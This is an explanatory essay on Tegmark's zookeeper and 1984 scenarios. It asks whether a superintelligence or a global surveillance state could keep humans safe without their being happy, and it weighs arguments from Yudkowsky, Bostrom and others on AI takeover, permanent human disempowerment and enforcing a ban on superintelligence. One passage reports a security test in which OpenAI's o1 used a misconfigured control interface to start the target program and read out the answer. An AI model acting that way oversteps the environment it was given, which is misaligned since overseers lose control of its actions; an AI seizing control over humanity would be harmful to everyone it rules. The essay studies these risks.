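# Zookeeper and 1984 scenarios: whether humans can be kept safe without being happy

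## The two scenarios and the question they raise

The zookeeper and 1984 scenarios are imagined long-term futures in which humans survive but live under a power they cannot remove. In the zookeeper scenario, an all-powerful AI confines some humans and looks after them like zoo animals. In the 1984 scenario, a worldwide surveillance state run by people permanently bans the research that could lead to such an AI. Both come from *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book by Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology.

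Both scenarios stem from a worry about superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at almost every intellectual task. In a chapter on the next 10,000 years, Tegmark sketches twelve ways AI could turn out. In some, superintelligence coexists with humans, either because they hold it captive or because it wants to. In others, superintelligence never appears because a guardian AI or a government prevents it, people return to medieval farming, or they lack an incentive to build it. Humans die out in three of the twelve. Tegmark recommends none of them. He reports that his friends and colleagues reached no consensus, and that those who liked a scenario tended to be bothered by something in it.

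### The zoo, the happiness factory and the surveillance state

The zookeeper AI does not need people. It keeps some of them, perhaps only a breeding population, as a curiosity, using a trivial share of its resources. Tegmark compares it with two kinder machines using Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which starts with food and shelter and rises towards meaning and purpose. One of the kinder machines attends to meaning, the other to education and fun. The zookeeper provides only for bodily needs and safety, and enriches the habitat just enough to make the humans interesting to watch. Tegmark points out that zoos today put their visitors before their pandas, so life in a human zoo would probably be less fulfilling than it could be.

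Good intentions could also lead to a zookeeper scenario. Suppose that designers instruct a friendly AI to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy while it improves itself. The AI confines people to a large "happiness factory", where it feeds them, keeps them healthy and entertains them with a mixture of virtual reality and recreational drugs. It puts the rest of the Earth, and everything beyond, to other uses. Tegmark gives this variant three sentences and does not mention whether the people inside like it. More than eight billion people are now alive, so the AI could also follow its instruction and still lose about seven in every eight.

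The 1984 scenario contains no superintelligence. Tegmark thinks only a global totalitarian state could make the world give up a powerful technology permanently, because any country that kept developing it would become rich and strong enough to take over the others. His imagined state records calls, emails, web searches, payments and movements, and uses machine learning well short of human level to search the records for signs of sedition. No particular person rules. People keep one another in check, no one can change the rules, and the system lasts for many millennia. Daily life need not be poor, and Tegmark introduces the scenario by asking whether things aren't pretty nice, technologically, the way they are.

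The chapter describes the unhappiness of the zoo's inhabitants in two ways. In its opening table of scenarios, they feel treated like zoo animals and "lament their fate". In the running text, they lament it "occasionally". The first wording describes an unhappy population, but people who occasionally lament their fate may be no gloomier than people are now, most of whom do so from time to time. The table's starker wording has circulated outside the book. Conn (2017) reproduced the table's entries in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* for the Future of Life Institute, and Tegmark's online *Superintelligence survey* (2017) directs readers to that summary before the question about which of the twelve futures they prefer. The survey page lists 14,866 respondents.

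In the chapter's closing summary, Tegmark adds to the confusion by classing the zookeeper as "friendly AI", alongside machines that, as he described them earlier, try to increase human happiness. The label suits the happiness factory but hardly fits an AI that keeps people as curiosities.

Most people in the 1984 scenario do not complain about missing the benefits that superintelligence could have brought, because the state has deleted the idea from the historical record. Their ignorance of this one loss is weak evidence that they are content in general. Tegmark does not say how they feel about living under permanent surveillance, which seems the more obvious thing to mind. He mentions only the occasional freethinker who dreams of a more open society, and adds that the ones who last long keep such dreams to themselves.

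### Safe, happy and in control

Some of this vagueness comes from the words "keeper" and "safe." A keeper is whoever holds lasting power over the population, whether an AI or a state. People are safe when they are protected from death, injury and deprivation, including harm done by the keeper. A state that shields everyone from superintelligence but makes its critics disappear has therefore made only some of its people safe. Safety also applies to individuals rather than the species, so preserving humanity through a small breeding population is not enough if nearly everyone else died before the zoo was set up.

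A provisional definition of happiness is feeling good and judging one's own life to be good. A drug might produce one without the other, and philosophers disagree about whether even both together are enough for happiness.

People are in control when they can change the rules they live under, individually or together. Feeling in control is not enough. In the protector god scenario, for example, another of Tegmark's futures, a hidden AI steers events for people's benefit while preserving their sense that they direct their own destiny.

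Tegmark keeps these matters apart. At the start of the chapter he asks readers whether they want humans or machines in control and, separately, whether they want to maximise positive experiences or minimise suffering. A second table in the chapter rates the twelve futures on properties that include human safety and human happiness. Three comparisons help to show how much a future's ratings on these two properties can differ.

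The benevolent dictator is a superintelligence that runs the world to make humans flourish. It has abolished poverty and disease and divided the Earth into sectors for learning, art, religion, wilderness and pleasure, which people can choose between. Everyone has a bracelet or implant that can watch, punish, sedate and kill them. Most people approve. Tegmark calls the result a highly enriched zoo, so this future differs from the zookeeper's more in quality and purpose than in freedom. Its designers foresaw that a morphine drip for everyone might maximise the happiness people report, so they did not make that the AI's only goal. Even so, many inhabitants come to find their lives pleasant but meaningless.

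Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes a similar outcome without a superintelligence. A World State grows its citizens in bottles, sorts them into castes before birth and conditions them to like the work they will do. There is no war and little illness, entertainment and casual sex are plentiful, and a drug called soma relieves bad moods. John, who grew up outside the system on a reservation in New Mexico, cannot bear London when a discontented official takes him there. Mustapha Mond, one of the world's controllers, explains that the state gave up high art and free science for the sake of stability. John answers by claiming the right to be unhappy, and later hangs himself. The citizens feel well and would call their lives good, so they are happy by the provisional definition. Readers who are disturbed by that conclusion have a reason to doubt the definition, or to think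 that happiness is not all they want.

George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) is much harsher than the scenario that borrows its title. Winston Smith lives in a shabby, rationed London where rocket bombs fall and the Party watches its members through screens in their homes. He rewrites old newspapers to match what the Party now says. He begins a forbidden love affair, the Thought Police arrest him, and an official, O'Brien, tortures him until he believes what the Party requires. By the end he loves Big Brother, the Party's figurehead. Tegmark keeps the surveillance, the doctored records and the idea that power lies with a system rather than a dictator, but he doesn't mention the endless war or the shortages.

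The grid below adds two more of his futures for contrast. The egalitarian utopia has no superintelligence, robots make goods for everyone, and people govern themselves. In the self-destruction scenario, humanity has no keeper and kills itself off, for instance through an accidental nuclear war.

| Future | Safe | Happy | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zookeeper scenario | Yes, for those inside | Unclear | No |
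| Happiness-factory variant | Yes, for those inside | Probably feel well; judgement of life unknown | No |
| 1984 scenario | Only those who conform | Unclear | No |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes, for those who obey | Mostly | No |
| *Brave New World* | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (the novel) | No | No | No |
| Egalitarian utopia | Mostly | Probably | Yes |
| Self-destruction | No | Open | Yes |

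The egalitarian utopia and the benevolent dictatorship differ mainly in control. Orwell's London and the zoo differ in safety, if the zoo's people lament their fate. That unhappy zoo differs from the benevolent dictatorship in happiness. So, at least on paper, each property can change while the other two stay roughly the same. Globaia's *How It Could Go* charts 26 possible AI futures on only two axes, the control that humans keep and the wellbeing that results. Two axes are too few here, because a miserable population that is safe needs a different position from one that is in danger.

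None of these futures is an undisputed example of people being safe but unhappy. The zookeeper scenario comes closest, but it qualifies only on the table's wording.

### Three questions in one

Fiction can show that safety without happiness is conceivable, but not that people would stay alive and well in that condition, since deep unhappiness can kill. Tegmark illustrates the boredom that overtakes people under the benevolent dictator with a 1989 novel by Julian Barnes, in which a man spends aeons getting everything he desires and finally asks to be annihilated. A keeper that lets people die when they want to does not keep them safe, and one that restrains, drugs or remakes them to prevent it either harms them or changes what they feel. Safety without happiness may therefore be possible only if the misery is not too deep.

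Tegmark uses accidental nuclear war to show how small yearly risks accumulate. If the chance is one in a thousand per year, the probability of at least one such war within 10,000 years is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%. Likewise, if an AI has one chance in a thousand each year of losing interest in its zoo, or a world state has one chance in a thousand of collapsing, the protection will almost certainly end within the 10,000 years that the chapter covers. For even odds of lasting that long, a constant yearly risk would have to stay below roughly one in 14,000. Such durable safety would require control close to lock-in, meaning a state of affairs so stable that the people living in it can no longer change it. The unhappiness might not last as long as the safety, since people born in the zoo would have no other life to compare with theirs.

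The last question is whether an observer could tell if the people in these scenarios were happy. In the benevolent dictatorship, people who want more freedom say nothing because they know that challenging the AI would be suicidal. In the 1984 scenario, only the freethinkers who stay silent survive. People in the happiness factory would answer any questionnaire under the influence of whatever the AI had given them, and Winston Smith would presumably say he was content after O'Brien had finished with him. A researcher who counted complaints in any of these places might find almost none, whether people were happy or afraid.

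## Why a superintelligence might keep humans, and in what conditions

A superintelligence could build better workers and scientists than people, so it would have no obvious need to keep humans. A zookeeper scenario depends on some other motive, which would also largely determine the conditions people would live in. A collector and an employer might keep the same people alive, but they would house them differently and forbid them different things.

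The idea is much older than Tegmark's book, though AI's pioneers tended to compare future humans with pets. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, told an interviewer in 1970 that people would survive only as long as computers allowed it and, with luck, as pets. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, told *Omni* magazine that he could imagine a time when people would be to robots what dogs are to humans. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* generously reads this one sentence as a picture of companionship and mutual love. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak made much the same prediction in 2015.

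Pet owners usually want affection, and most mind if their pet is miserable. But people who were fond of bulldogs bred them for flat faces that leave many of the dogs short of breath. So a pet will probably get more affection than a zoo animal, but it has no more control over its life, and its owner may remake it.

### Routes to a human zoo

Tegmark's zookeeper AI keeps humans mainly out of curiosity. Tegmark compares them to pandas in zoos and vintage computers in museums, but a zoo has to keep its pandas alive and fed, while a museum can leave an old computer switched off in a glass case. An AI would have a reason to build a zoo for people only if it wanted to watch them living. If its interest in people were more like a museum's interest in old computers, it might be satisfied with frozen embryos or a good simulation.

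The hierarchy of needs that the psychologist Maslow proposed in 1943 helps to describe what such a keeper would provide. Physiological needs such as food and sleep come first, followed by safety, love and belonging, esteem, and finally self-actualisation, his term for becoming everything one is capable of being. He thought that the lower needs generally take priority, and that once one need is met, people begin to feel the next. The zookeeper that Tegmark describes meets only the first two levels of need, apart from providing a little enrichment.

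Tegmark does not say what Maslow's theory predicts for the people inside. If satisfied needs make way for higher ones, people who are reliably fed and protected should feel the lack of everything else more sharply than people who are struggling to eat. However, psychologists have since questioned Maslow's fixed order of needs. The AI also need not meet every need itself, because people who live together can give one another love and respect without using its resources, provided it leaves their families and friendships alone. They would find it harder to arrange work that matters to anyone outside the enclosure.

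A conservationist AI would value the species, or something the species carries. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) suggests an "insurance" principle, that conscious superintelligences would guard older species because some qualities might otherwise disappear for good. Van Belle thinks this would matter most if machines without biological bodies could not reproduce human sensations. He gives the principle a "high" confidence level, although he also states that no empirical evidence supports any of the principles on his list. He gives the same confidence level to a principle that the AI would put its own needs first and grant lesser minds fewer rights and resources. Together, the two principles describe something like a nature reserve. The AI would maintain a varied population in suitable surroundings, perhaps better ones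 than a collector would provide. It might well decide who has children, and it would have less reason to care about any particular person.

An AI might instead care a little about how people's lives go. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong post, describes a future in which humanity survives but never regains real power. People in this future enjoy any quality of life that modest resources allow. They miss out on nearly all of the roughly four billion galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach, and with them the chance to grow into minds as powerful as the ones in charge. The AI doesn't have to direct their daily lives. The post compares its rule to the laws of physics, which govern everything people do without coercing anyone. This is easily the best of the routes for the inhabitants, and many would hardly call it a zoo, although they could not change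 the limits the AI had set.

A superintelligence might also keep people as a backup workforce. A severe solar storm, or a fault that spread through every machine, could disable the AI's hardware, and humans, who live on food and heal themselves, could restart it. The AI would keep these people healthy, trained and equipped. It would also want them reasonably content, since resentful caretakers might refuse to help at the critical moment. It would withhold independence and any knowledge that might be useful in a revolt. However, an AI able to run the world could instead bury spare machines in several places, which would not rebel. People made thoroughly obedient may also lose the ability to improvise that made them worth keeping.

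In Tegmark's happiness factory scenario, an AI is ordered to keep at least a billion people safe and happy, and it can meet both requirements with few resources. An AI with other uses for land and energy has no reason to exceed the minimum. Confinement is safer than travel, sport or politics, and drugs and virtual reality can produce good feelings with less effort than providing an interesting life would take. The AI does not provide freedom, truth or purpose because its designers did not mention them. It bears no one any ill will, but the order does not protect people beyond the required minimum.

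### What it would cost to spare the Earth

People who expect humanity to survive often point out how few resources an AI would give up by sparing humans. An AI might surround the Sun with a Dyson shell, a structure of collectors that catches all its light, and leave a hole so that sunlight still reaches the Earth. At the Earth's distance *d*, the Sun's light is spread evenly over a sphere of area 4π*d*². The Earth, with radius *r*, blocks a disc of area π*r*², so it receives a fraction (*r*/2*d*)² of the total. With *r* = 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and *d* = 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, the AI would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion.

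Keeping the people without the planet would take even less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 200,000 times as much power. A billion people in a happiness factory would need 100 gigawatts, and a breeding population of 10,000 would need one megawatt. Growing food and heating buildings would multiply these figures, but they would still be tiny compared with the output of a star.

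Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts the arithmetic but doesn't think it means a superintelligence would spare the Earth. MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, which he wrote in 2024, responds to effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. Some of them argue that the solar system is large enough for superintelligences to leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky gives the example of Bernard Arnault, a French luxury-goods magnate with a fortune of $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is $77, which Arnault could easily afford to give to anyone who would like it, but he doesn't, because he would have to want to. Yudkowsky argues that an AI would likewise give up even a tiny share of its resources only for something it valued.

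He also considers whether people could trade for the sunlight they need. The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, while Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries still end up with 30 of each, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. However, the law assumes that both trading partners will go on existing. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but owners sent many of them to slaughter because the work no longer paid for the hay. People would be in the same position if a superintelligence could gain more by using their sunlight itself than by trading with them.

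The argument only works if the AI wants all the sunlight. Yudkowsky's evidence is a security test of OpenAI's model o1, in which the program the model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface, used it to launch a new copy of the program, and had the copy print out the answer. This is persistence on a task that people had set, which is very different from trying to enclose a star. His commercial argument is more convincing. A company that built an unambitious AI would be disappointed and build another, and if that company stopped, a competitor would continue. Even a lazy AI might build an energetic assistant, because that could be the easiest option.

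Keeping people would use sunlight and could also be dangerous. Tegmark suggests that an AI indifferent to humans might still feel threatened by their thousands of hydrogen bombs on hair-trigger alert. People left to themselves might also build a rival AI. A superintelligence could presumably remove both threats, but only by disarming people and restricting what they build or research. Even a keeper with no interest in running people's lives would therefore have a reason to watch them.

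### Whether a little concern would be enough

Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences will not spare the Earth if they don't care about anyone on it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* accepts this but disputes how much they would need to care. If humans discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, most people would not want it to die out or suffer, provided that saving it was safe and took almost no resources. An AI might feel the same about people if it had learned from human writing, or if its developers had partly succeeded in giving it good values. Because sparing humans would take so few of its resources, even very weak concern could be enough.

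The human record with other species looks discouraging. By Tegmark's count, people have driven eight of eleven elephant species extinct and killed most of the animals in the remaining three, partly for tusks to carve into status symbols. The post responds that recent extinctions mostly involve species that take a lot of resources to save, while farm animals suffer because people extract something from them. A mature superintelligence would want nothing from humans and could protect them with very few of its resources. This argument works better for farm animals than for elephants, since people didn't need ivory ornaments to survive but still cared about them more than about the elephants.

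One reader of the post called the equilibrium fragile, because AIs that valued people slightly less would use the resources for something else, and AIs that valued them slightly more would share power. This seems overstated, since many people give money to protect tigers without wanting to consult them about land use. Another reader applied the Arnault comparison but qualified it with the example of Jeff Bezos, who recovered Apollo 11's rocket engines from the seabed and gave them to the Smithsonian. Very rich people sometimes spend money on things of no practical use to them, but the beneficiaries don't choose the gift. The reader suggested that humanity's gift might be storage for its brain scans.

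Timing is a more serious problem. A third reader imagined an AI that cared about people a little but was in a hurry, so it turned the living world into computing hardware before it had a way to preserve humans. The post's author replied that a stingy superintelligence could restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, but conceded that it would still have killed everyone now alive.

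Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, think that survival of any kind is improbable. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call extinction "overwhelmingly more likely". They compare building superintelligence to drinking poison. A doctor might conceivably save the drinker with a miracle cure that left him paralysed from the neck down, but that is no reason to drink. Their two central reasons for pessimism, given in another part of the supplement, *Its Favorite Things*, are that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly.

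The argument depends mostly on the claim about caring, which is hard to establish. In 2024, Yudkowsky imagined that training might leave an AI with a hundred assorted desires, one of which could always use more energy. But if that training relies heavily on human language and human approval, any of those desires might also involve people.

This is limited comfort, because an AI that wanted something like humans could have no wish for them to be free, happy or unaltered. Suppose an AI trained to please its users ends up wanting to be thanked. Ordinary people are an inefficient source of thanks, since they sleep, complain and have other things to do. A population bred or engineered for gratitude would do better, and a program that imitated gratitude might do better still. Such an AI would keep whichever human traits served its purpose, much as the bulldog's breeders did.

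Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, distinguishes between humans losing control and humans dying. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'* (2026) reports his September 2026 warning that AI systems could reshape the world and leave humanity as a protected curiosity. The headline's "will" is stronger than the "could" in the article's summary. Two months later, on the podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) introduced him as believing that AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that misaligned AIs, meaning ones whose goals differ from those their makers intended, would probably be in charge in a couple of years unless the companies slowed down substantially, but he did not think everyone would probably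 be dead by then.

His fellow guest, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, expected AI to advance more slowly. They also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people, and how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice. This is about the only direct evidence on whether AIs care about people. It is consistent with the hope that human writing and training give AIs some real concern for us. But current AIs are under pressure because people can still correct or replace them, and a superintelligence would not be. The evidence makes it harder to be sure of extinction, but it is too thin to make a comfortable survival the likely outcome.

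### Whether contentment is cheap

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also claims that the survivors would live well. A superintelligence would be short of matter and energy but not of skill, so once it had set some resources aside for people, it would have no reason to use those resources badly. The energy needed would also be small. A kilowatt of computing for each of a billion people, spent on their education, medicine and entertainment, would be ten times what their bodies use but only about one part in 170,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

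If keeping humans content takes so few resources, something about the keeper, rather than a lack of resources, must explain why the humans in its zoo are unhappy. The keeper might be indifferent to how they feel, be mistaken about it, or need them to be unhappy for some purpose.

An AI that was completely indifferent to people would not keep any. An indifferent keeper must therefore want people to exist but not care how they feel, like Tegmark's collector. Yudkowsky's point about sunlight then applies to happiness too. However few resources it would take to make people content, the keeper has no reason to spend them unless it wants people to be content. It does have a practical reason to prevent extreme misery, because if people killed themselves or refused to have children, it would have no one left to keep. Real zoos have had trouble with animals that will not breed. Short of that, people's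 mood would depend on how good a life they could make from food, safety and one another's company, and some might be quite content.

A mistaken keeper wants people to be happy but judges their happiness by the wrong signs, such as smiles or an absence of complaints. A superintelligence should notice this error quickly. An error in its goal is more likely to persist. An AI whose makers told it to maximise smiling may understand that the smiling people are miserable but have no reason to act on that knowledge.

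Human unhappiness could also be useful to a superintelligence. An AI that wanted to study how people grieve, compete or rebel would need subjects who did so, and drugging them into contentment would spoil the research. An AI that kept people for entertainment might find conflict more fun to watch. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is optimistic about living conditions because it assumes a superintelligence would have no use for humans, and so would run no process that hurt them as a side effect. But studying people and exhibiting them are both uses, so the post's reassurance applies to a keeper that cares about people's welfare but not to the merely curious kind that Tegmark describes.

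People might also be unhappy under a keeper that cares about them and understands them, if they mind being kept. In reply to a reader, the post's author says disempowerment is the one harm that would take a superintelligence a lot of resources to fix, because real power over the future requires matter and energy that the AI wants for itself. The keeper could therefore make people who resent their powerlessness content with few resources only if it were willing to deceive, drug or alter them. If it is too scrupulous to do that and too selfish to hand over control, the people it keeps could be very comfortable and still want to leave.

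## How a surveillance state would keep people safe, and whether it needs their consent

The government in the 1984 scenario has a harder job than a superintelligent zookeeper. It must stop people everywhere from ever building what it has banned, and its officials are no cleverer than the population they watch. They also come from that population, so the government has to worry about its own police too.

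### Whether a ban needs a world state

Tegmark thinks a lasting ban needs a totalitarian world state, because any country that defied the ban would grow rich and strong enough to overpower the rest. He notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler reached the same conclusion.

His historical example is the First Opium War, which began in 1839. The Chinese had invented gunpowder but had developed firearms less aggressively than the Europeans, and Britain defeated them. China had never decided to give up guns, though, so Japan is a closer example. Its Tokugawa rulers restricted gun-making in the seventeenth century. Historians disagree about how far the country gave up firearms, but its weapons changed little for two hundred years. The restrictions worked only while foreigners stayed away. In 1853 American warships arrived with guns that Japan could not match,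 and the government soon opened its ports.

Arms-control treaties suggest that countries can limit their weapons without a world government. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them now, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), partly credits treaties. The record with other weapons is mixed. By 2023 inspectors had confirmed that all declared chemical weapons had been destroyed, but Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining the treaty that bans them. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running a huge germ-weapons programme.

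Most of these treaties are a weak test of Tegmark's argument, because weapons like nerve gas don't make their owners rich. Countries mostly kept the weapons that gave them a large advantage. The world had 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak of the Cold War. Bostrom points out that getting rid of most of them would have made everyone safer and saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Superintelligence could bring both wealth and military power, so the temptation to cheat on a treaty would be greater.

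However, if a superintelligence was likely to escape control, a country that broke a ban on building one could be destroyed along with everyone else. A government that understood this would have little reason to cheat, but everyone able to build the AI would have to agree about the danger. Suppose twenty governments and companies could build it, and each had an independent 5% chance of deciding that the risk was exaggerated. The chance that at least one would go ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Widespread agreement would therefore make a ban easier to enforce, but wouldn't remove the need for enforcement.

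Current proposals to halt the development of superintelligence try to avoid policing everybody. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. It does not say who would enforce the ban. The following month, researchers at MIRI published a much more detailed draft agreement, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, track the specialised chips involved and check how their owners used them. Only a few companies can make these chips, and a large data centre is hard to hide, so the inspections might resemble those at nuclear plants.

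This would be far milder than the 1984 scenario, and it weakens the claim that only totalitarianism could work. But a ban on chips might not be enough for long. If secret research halved the computing needed for a superintelligence every ten years, the requirement would fall about a thousandfold in a century. Inspectors would then have to look for machines in basements instead of enormous data centres, and governments would have a growing reason to police the research itself, which people can do at home. The MIRI draft already outlaws some of this research. Tegmark's argument is more convincing for a ban lasting millennia than for one lasting decades.

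### The case for watching everyone

Bostrom has made the most careful argument for policing on that scale, and it covers more than AI. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

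In his main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have to persuade other physicists not to publish, but explaining why would spread the idea. Closing the physics departments would not help much either, because the expelled students would wonder what the secret was and some would work it out.

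Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably settle high-stakes problems between states, and motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. He does not claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

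The argument for preventive policing is that even a tiny fraction of a very large population can be many dangerous people. If one person in a million would destroy a city regardless of the penalty, a world of 8.2 billion people contains 8,200 of them. Punishment would come too late, so the police would have to catch them while they are preparing. That is possible only if the preparations take long enough for the police to intervene and look different from harmless activities.

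Watching individuals does not stop governments that want the dangerous technology for themselves, and Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might tempt them. He argues that the world would then need an authority able to restrain states. One dominant superpower would satisfy his hypothesis. Superintelligence could require both surveillance of individuals and restraint of states. It is a problem between states and large companies while building it takes a giant data centre, but it would become more like the homemade bomb if a hobbyist could build it.

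Bostrom does not recommend any of this, and says he is setting out one consideration among many. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom describes a world government as a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, no other country would remain as an example of a better way to live. He wants the police to be able to stop only acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, but they could use equipment that reliably prevents bomb-making to stop members of an unpopular religion from meeting just as reliably.

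### From forty telephones to everyone

A surveillance state has to collect information, connect it to particular people, predict who will cause trouble and stop them. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied on about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informers to do this in a country of 16 million.

Tegmark illustrates the Stasi's limits with Wolfgang Schmidt, a former lieutenant colonel who could tap only forty phones at a time and had to drop one person to add another. In the original interview, reported in *Memories of Stasi color Germans' view of U.S. surveillance programs* (Schofield, 2013), forty was the limit for Schmidt's department, not the whole Stasi. Schmidt said that the American surveillance programmes revealed by Edward Snowden would have been a dream come true. Tegmark leaves out that Schmidt also said he was appalled, and that he thought it naive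 to expect a government to collect information without using it. Schmidt is hardly a neutral witness, and *The Stasi and the HV A* (Spiekermann, 2014) calls him a central figure in East German historical revisionism.

Collecting information is no longer the main obstacle. IMD, a Swiss business school, cites an estimate by the analysts IHS Markit that China has more than 600 million surveillance cameras, or one for every two or three people. Many have software that can identify a face within seconds, so identification is largely automatic too. The estimate does not cover how many of the cameras the police can watch, or how well their systems work together.

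The Stasi had more trouble making sense of what it collected. It followed the political activist Reinhard Weisshuhn for fifteen years, and officers had to write and read a file of 9,000 pages, nearly two pages a day. Stefan Wolle, a museum curator who looked through Stasi records after the Berlin Wall fell, found mostly office gossip. He told Schofield that almost everything collected by mass surveillance is worthless. This was a good objection when people had to do the sorting. A language model can read a whole country's gossip and pick out the few remarks that interest the police, so processing the worthless material costs little more than the electricity.

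Some officials seem to want help of this kind. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of movements by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The request doesn't show that the system existed or worked.

Democracies have also argued about mass surveillance. In February 2026 the US Department of War demanded that the AI company Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI soon made an agreement with the department that, according to OpenAI, also ruled out domestic mass surveillance. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute on 27 February, Tegmark said that people's safety and basic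 rights should not depend on a company's internal policy, and asked lawmakers to put the restrictions into law. A company's refusal protects people only while every capable competitor also refuses, and it doesn't protect them from a government that has its own models.

Predicting who will do something terrible is much harder than reading their messages. Suppose a program identifies 99% of the 8,200 potential city-destroyers and wrongly accuses only one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about 8,100 of the potential destroyers, along with 8.2 million innocent people. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. Even that ratio would require a program that wrongly accuses only about one innocent person in ten thousand.

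A state can tolerate more mistaken arrests when it wants to suppress dissent than when it wants to stop people who would destroy a city, because dissenters are more common and arresting the wrong person still frightens others. But if the police arrest obedient people almost as often as dissenters, obedience offers little protection, and people have less reason to obey.

In what Bostrom calls the High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask for an explanation over the audio link or send a drone or a police unit. Most interventions would probably stop short of arrest. Bostrom calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1% of world GDP, and the savings on ordinary crime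 might cover the cost.

The Stasi also learned to avoid arresting dissidents. Increasingly, it spread rumours about them, ruined their careers and turned their friends against them, often without their knowing who was responsible. This took a lot of staff time. Software could do something similar to millions of people by quietly rejecting their applications for jobs, loans or travel permits.

### When the state is the danger

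Surveillance can protect people from one another, but not from the people who run it. The political scientist R. J. Rummel, in *Death by Government* (1994), estimated that governments killed about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, excluding deaths in battle. He later raised his total for the twentieth century to 262 million, mainly by adding deaths under colonial rule and deaths from the Chinese famine that began in the late 1950s, which he had come to blame on Mao.

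These totals are very uncertain. Rummel combined published estimates of uneven quality and chose figures between the extremes. He attributed about 62 million deaths to the Soviet Union, most of them under Stalin. Using Soviet archives, the historian Timothy Snyder estimated in 2011 that Stalin's regime deliberately killed around six million civilians, or nine million including foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps. Part of the disagreement is over when famine deaths count as killings by a government that took people's grain.

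Even by Snyder's figures, it is hard to regard totalitarian rule as protection. A world state would at least have no foreign armies to fight, which could prevent wars that might otherwise kill tens of millions. But its victims would have nowhere to flee, and no other country could rescue them. The Khmer Rouge killed around a fifth of Cambodia's people in less than four years, and stopped only because Vietnam invaded.

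More surveillance might also mean less killing. A government that can identify individual opponents early has less reason to murder whole categories of people in case they are dangerous. East Germany in its last decades was oppressive, but it killed very few people compared with Stalin's Soviet Union. This is some reason to think a mature surveillance state could be fairly safe for those who conform. Their safety would still depend on the restraint of officials whom nobody outside the government could remove.

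### Whether unhappy people would revolt

The philosopher David Hume observed in 1741 that the governed always have force on their side, so rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. Even if enough people were miserable, they would need to know that others were willing to disobey before doing so themselves.

The economist Timur Kuran (1989) based a theory of revolution on this. He argued that a regime most people privately hate may have wide support in public because nobody wants to be the first to oppose it. The regime looks stable until a small shock brings it down. Neither the CIA nor the KGB foresaw the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979.

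Kuran's theory builds on the threshold model, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) explained with the example of riots. As a riot grows, the police become less likely to catch any particular rioter, so joining becomes safer. A person's threshold is the share of the population that must already be protesting before that person will join. It depends on how much the person wants change and how much danger they will accept.

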